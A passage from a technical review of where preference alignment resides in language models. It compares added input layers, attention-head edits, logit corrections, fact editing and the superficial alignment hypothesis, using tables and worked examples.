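| Raina and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Nearly rank-one shift | 22–30 of 32 | 69–94% |
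| Das and colleagues | Several families | Compression and smoother predictions | Usually 21–30 | Roughly the top third |
| Laubrock | Two with stage checkpoints | Weights behind authorship judgments | Early | Not given as a share |
| | Base and post-trained models | Weights behind judgments of negated statements | Middle | Not given as a share |

Probes usually detect preferences best in layers around the middle of the model or somewhat above it. This is plausible regardless of what tuning changes, because a model has to process a response before it can represent the response's quality, and its last layers are closely tied to predicting the next token. *Hierarchical Alignment* also found that when only some layers are trained, training the middle ones works best. The two results may be related, since a layer that receives information about quality can use it, but probing ordinarily tuned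 models doesn't establish that they are.

The hidden states seem to change most near the top, at least in OLMo, Tülu and LLaMA-2-7B, but the largest change may appear far from the layer that caused it. Suppose an added input layer makes a small change to the vectors entering 32 frozen layers, and each of those layers enlarges the difference by 10%. After the last layer, the difference is $1.1^{32}$, or about 21, times as large. The hidden states would therefore change most at the final layer, even though training changed only the added input layer.

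The most direct of the three questions is whether swapping states changes the output, because it tests an effect on what the model does. The only evidence specific to preferences comes from Chaudhury's one small model pair, where the effect peaked at half depth, and it has the problems described above. Patching can show that a set of states is enough to transfer a behaviour, but showing which weights produced those states also requires stitching or comparisons between neighbouring layers.

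OLMo's separate SFT and DPO checkpoints would allow a much better test. An experimenter could combine the first few layers of the DPO checkpoint with the remaining layers of the SFT checkpoint, then add DPO layers one at a time and have a judge compare the responses. The two checkpoints should be more alike than a base model and its Instruct version, so the upper layers would receive states closer to those they were trained on. If the first few DPO layers produced most of the gain in win rate, ordinary tuning would be acting largely near the input, as Zhu and colleagues' method does by design. If the gain appeared only once the DPO layers extended into the middle or upper part of the model, the input layer added by their method would be producing similar scores through a different mechanism.

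## What success at one site shows about where alignment is stored

Zhu and colleagues trained only an added input layer, kept every original layer frozen, and came close to the results of full preference tuning. The conclusion that alignment is therefore stored at the input rests on three premises. The first is that training the input layer alone produced the preferred behaviour. The second is that the frozen layers did not change, so they can't hold anything learned in preference training. The third is that if training one part of a model is enough to produce a behaviour, that part stores the behaviour.

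The first premise holds for judged win rates, though not for arithmetic or, in one model, for second turns. The second is true by design. The third is false, and a very small model shows why. Suppose the tendency to give the preferred response is

$$z=c\,g\,s$$

where $s$ is a signal at the input, $g$ is a gain in the middle and $c$ is a weight at the output. All three start at 1, and the preferred behaviour needs $z=3$. Training only $s$ works, because $s$ can rise to 3. So does training only $g$ or only $c$. If success implied storage, these three experiments would each place the whole behaviour somewhere different. Ordinary gradient descent on all three numbers raises each to about 1.44, which none of the restricted experiments would have predicted.

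The trained part may also hold much less than the behaviour. Suppose the frozen layers can already write either a bare answer or an explained one, and they write the explained one whenever a certain feature of their input is positive. A trained input layer then only has to make that feature positive. It would hold a signal that selects explanations, and the frozen layers would still compute them. (As the transformer with random weights showed, they need not have learned to do so in advance.)

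With 222 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer could hold far more than a switch. To test whether it does, an experimenter could average the change it makes to token vectors over many texts, then add that average vector to every token in place of the layer. If most of the gain survived, the layer would be little more than a switch, but if the gain vanished, it would have to come from changes that vary with the text.

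### Edits at one attention head

Wang and Veitch came close to building the three-number example in a real model. They had earlier edited sets of 16 attention heads, but a sceptic could object that 16 heads give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. So they drew 24 heads at random from the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B and trained a separate edit at each. Edits at five of the 24 heads made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as their broadest edit did. None of those five heads stood out when probes tested the heads for information about truthfulness.

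The "broadest edit" was a rank-1 LoRA on the attention output matrices, which is well short of tuning every weight. An edit at one head adds a fixed vector through that head, multiplied by a number that depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it can use information from the other heads too.

Whether location seemed to matter depended on the editing method. An older technique adds a vector computed from the difference between true and false answers. With that technique, heads chosen by probes did far better than random ones. That advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edits instead. Probe-chosen heads kept a slight lead on multiple-choice scores, so they may have a special connection with the probabilities of fixed answers, but not with what the model writes.

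In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that trained edits worked better at chosen heads than at random ones. They chose heads by setting each one's output to zero and measuring how the preference changed. In one test, the model gets a passage that contradicts a well-known fact, and the preferred answer is the one that follows the passage. On Llama-3-8B, edits at the chosen heads produced the preferred answer in 79% of cases, compared with 62% to 66% for three random sets of heads. Edits at heads selected by the older probe-based method, which Wang and Veitch had found no better than chance, reached 86%.

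Part of the disagreement may arise because Zhang and colleagues used a cruder edit than Wang and Veitch in the passage test, adding the same vector whatever the text. A crude edit probably needs a well-placed site, while a more flexible one can compensate for a poor site. This doesn't explain everything, because Zhang and colleagues used text-dependent edits on summarisation and their chosen heads still outperformed the best random set, by about 4 points on GPT-J-6B and about 7.5 on Qwen2.5-14B. They tested only three random sets per model, so it is hard to tell how many other good sets exist.

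### Whether a few heads match full tuning

CAST, an editing method from Zhang and colleagues, freezes the model's weights and trains small changes to the outputs of four or eight attention heads, using a DPO-style loss. The edits contain between 256 and 16,384 trained numbers. The smallest edit uses one vector of 64 numbers for each of four heads in GPT-2-large.

The table gives results for the passage test and for summarising online posts. "Contains" is the percentage of outputs that include the passage's answer, and "exact" is the percentage that are only that answer. The summary scores are win rates against human-written summaries. LoReFT is another method that trains edits to hidden states, and LION is a tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

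| Model and measure | Before preference tuning | DPO | CAST, prompt and response | CAST, prompt only | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, contains | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.93 | 82.52 | 82.96 |
| Llama-3-8B, exact | 3.71 | 43.99 | 0.00 | 64.65 | 52.05 |
| Qwen2-7B, contains | 39.26 | 79.30 | 82.96 | 66.75 | 89.94 |
| Qwen2-7B, exact | 0.15 | 3.86 | 16.31 | 24.95 | 77.25 |
| GPT-J-6B, summaries | 44.43 | 62.11 | 61.72 | 52.83 | 47.07 |
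| LION, summaries | 71.39 | 84.67 | 79.10 | 82.81 | 67.48 |

Excluding exact-match scores, CAST on both prompt and response trails DPO by 0.4 to 7 points in three of the four comparisons and leads by 3.7 in the fourth. These scores are close to those of full preference tuning and far above those of the starting models. Neither version of CAST is best in every row, so choosing the better one each time would overstate its performance. The exact-match scores also show how uneven the edits are. On Llama-3-8B, the first version included the right answer in 82% of outputs but never gave it alone.

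The DPO models were published checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues did not match the training data or compute. The preferences are also narrower than a general preference for good answers. Even so, the edits act inside the network and leave the input embeddings unchanged, so a preference-trained change can be effective without being made at the input.

Success at a few heads also does not show that DPO works through those heads. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers on the preferred answer, before and after DPO. The effects changed by an average of 1.00 on the logit scale, and in eight layers the average effect changed sign. Changes in earlier layers could have caused some of these shifts, but ordinary DPO evidently altered far more of the computation than eight heads. Adding CAST after DPO also raised the models' summary scores in most cases,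 up to 68.55% on GPT-J-6B, so the two methods probably made different changes.

### An early method without preference data

*Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes AlignEZ, an older attempt to align a language model by editing its hidden states. AlignEZ uses no human preferences and trains none of the model's weights. A base model first describes how a helpful assistant and a malicious one would answer a request, then writes both answers. AlignEZ extracts a "helpful" direction and a "harmful" direction at each layer from the hidden states of these answers. It trains only small linear probes, which find the harmful direction.

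As the model generates text, AlignEZ edits the MLP outputs at selected layers. It removes the part of each output that lies along the harmful direction, then doubles the part along the helpful one. For example, if the harmful direction is (0, 1) and the helpful direction is (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0) after the first step and (6, 0) after the second.

Adila and colleagues report that AlignEZ closes 31.6% of the gap between base and tuned models, averaged over three models and six sets of requests. That average seems generous. In three of the 18 cases, the tuned model did worse than the base model, so there was no gap to close. Counting two of those cases as 100% and the third as zero gives the published figure. The other 15 cases average about 25%. For Llama-2-7B, whose tuned version clearly beat the base model on all six sets, the average is about 16%.

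AlignEZ improves on a base model but falls well short of full tuning. This may be partly because it computes the helpful direction from helpful answers alone, so the direction could mostly reflect what any two answers have in common. When Adila and colleagues added AlignEZ to Mistral-7B models trained with DPO on part of UltraFeedback, the net gain in wins was 3.0 points for the model trained on 1% of the data and 0.9 points for the one trained on 25%.

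### Corrections after the last layer

PALC acts at the other end of the network from the added input layer. Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, freeze the model and train a small module that reads its hidden states and produces a correction for every logit. The module first compresses the hidden state to a much shorter vector, which keeps the number of parameters low. With $h$ for the final hidden state and $z$ for the original logits, the correction has the form

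$$z'=z+\gamma\,W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The module can't ask the frozen layers to process anything again before the next token. If a preference depends on whether the question contains a false assumption, the final hidden state must already carry that information. The chosen token then goes back in at the bottom, so a correction to one word can still redirect everything the model writes afterwards.

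Lee and In claim better results than most methods that align a frozen model while it runs, which is a weaker claim than matching DPO. Figures in an unofficial summary of *PALC* would explain the weaker claim, though they need checking against the paper. According to the summary, a 9.2-million-parameter module on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model won 58.2% of comparisons with the SFT model alone, counting ties as half, and 41.2% of comparisons with a DPO-tuned model. If those figures are right, correcting the logits improves the model but falls well short of full preference tuning.

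*GenARM* makes a stronger claim for intervening at the output end. It trains a separate reward model to score possible next tokens and uses the scores to guide a frozen language model, reportedly matching methods that tune the weights. The reward model seems to supply the preferences, while most of the text still comes from the frozen model. If successfully training a part meant that the part stored the behaviour, GenARM's alignment would be stored entirely outside the language model, which seems less plausible.

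### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change information in a model is where the model carries it. They used facts, which are easier to trace than preferences because preferences affect so many responses.

They located facts with causal tracing. GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. That drop alone doesn't show that the embeddings store the city, because corrupting the building's name would also prevent later layers from retrieving a fact stored there. The experimenter then copies MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers of the run without noise into the noisy run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.5, those layers have restored about 54% of what the noise removed.

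The experiments mostly used ROME to edit the fact. This method changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Success was measured as the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved. An edit that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.97 would score 0.97.

The finding that tracing gives almost no guidance on where to edit is based on 652 facts. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

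ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this ceiling effect can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where results varied more. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

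They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the running total, which would explain why edits succeed both below and above the layers where tracing finds the fact. An added input layer may work similarly, making an early change that outweighs what the frozen layers would otherwise do. The analogy is loose, because ROME forces one answer to one kind of prompt, while preference tuning changes a tendency across all prompts. Wang and Veitch's work on single heads is closer to preference tuning and supports the same conclusion about successful edits.

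### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If small changes at several sites can produce much the same behaviour, the frozen model may already have contained nearly all of it. This is roughly the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and argued that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches them which formats to use when responding to users.

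Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the support for the superficial alignment hypothesis into three kinds. A model can adapt to a new task from very few examples, through changes to very few parameters, or with no change to its weights, as URIAL's prompts suggest. They also note that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics can end up arguing about different claims.

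The main objection is that post-training can improve reasoning as well as select a format, even if preference tuning on general conversations often only selects a format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a handful of examples gives Llama and Mistral models the right style, but that scores on mathematics and multi-step questions keep rising as a power law with more examples. It also reports that further training made models better at using new knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, while later reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

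Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with a length. Given a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity of reaching score $\delta$ on task $T$ is the length of the shortest program that does it:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program's length includes any prompt, training data or new weights it contains. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program gives an upper bound on it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

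By this measure, the added input layer is weak evidence that alignment is superficial. Its 222 million parameters take up 444 megabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 3,000 times as much. The layer might compress a great deal, but no one has shown that it does. CAST's largest edit would take about 33 kilobytes, so it is far better evidence that a small amount of information can select a preference.

Both methods started from models that had already been through SFT or instruction tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Earlier tuning, rather than pretraining, may therefore partly explain why a later preference edit can be small.

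The hypothesis would explain why changing any one of so many sites can be enough for alignment. If the frozen layers can already produce the preferred kind of answer, a prompt, an input layer or a few edited heads may only need to make such answers more likely. But program length is the same wherever the change is made, so the hypothesis is no reason to favour the input over any other site.

The hypothesis also has trouble explaining the side effects. If training the input layer only selected a format, it is not obvious why Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics fell by nearly ten points. A supporter could answer that a change of format can lower accuracy without destroying any ability, as it did when a trained input layer made a reasoning model skip its working. The ability does survive in the frozen weights, since removing the layer restores the SFT model exactly. The decline on second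 turns is harder to explain this way, because full DPO on the same preference pairs improved second-turn performance. Two changes that supposedly select the same style had opposite effects on the model's use of earlier conversation, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the site or the method should matter.

### Storing a difference

A defender of the input view can give up the claim about abilities and still say that the input layer stores what preference tuning added. The SFT model and the model with the added layer have the same frozen weights, so whatever makes them behave differently must be in the new layer, even if the ability to act on it is in the layers above.

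This is correct, and it took an experiment to establish. There might have been no change at the input that would make the frozen layers behave as preferred, just as some soft prompts can't fit certain pairs of examples. Zhu and colleagues showed that such a change exists, that one layer can hold it, and that an operator can switch it off.

But by the same reasoning, the difference would be in eight attention heads when Zhang and colleagues train those heads, and in the logit module when Lee and In train that. In each case, the difference is in the parameters the experimenters chose to train. It is also meaningful only with the frozen layers it was trained with, much as a file listing the changes to a program is useless without the original program.

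When DPO tunes a full model, the difference from the SFT model is spread over whichever of its billions of weights changed. A tuned input layer with similar scores may not contain the same difference in a more compact form. On Qwen2.5-7B it doesn't seem to, given how far the two tuned models diverged on second turns and under extrapolation.
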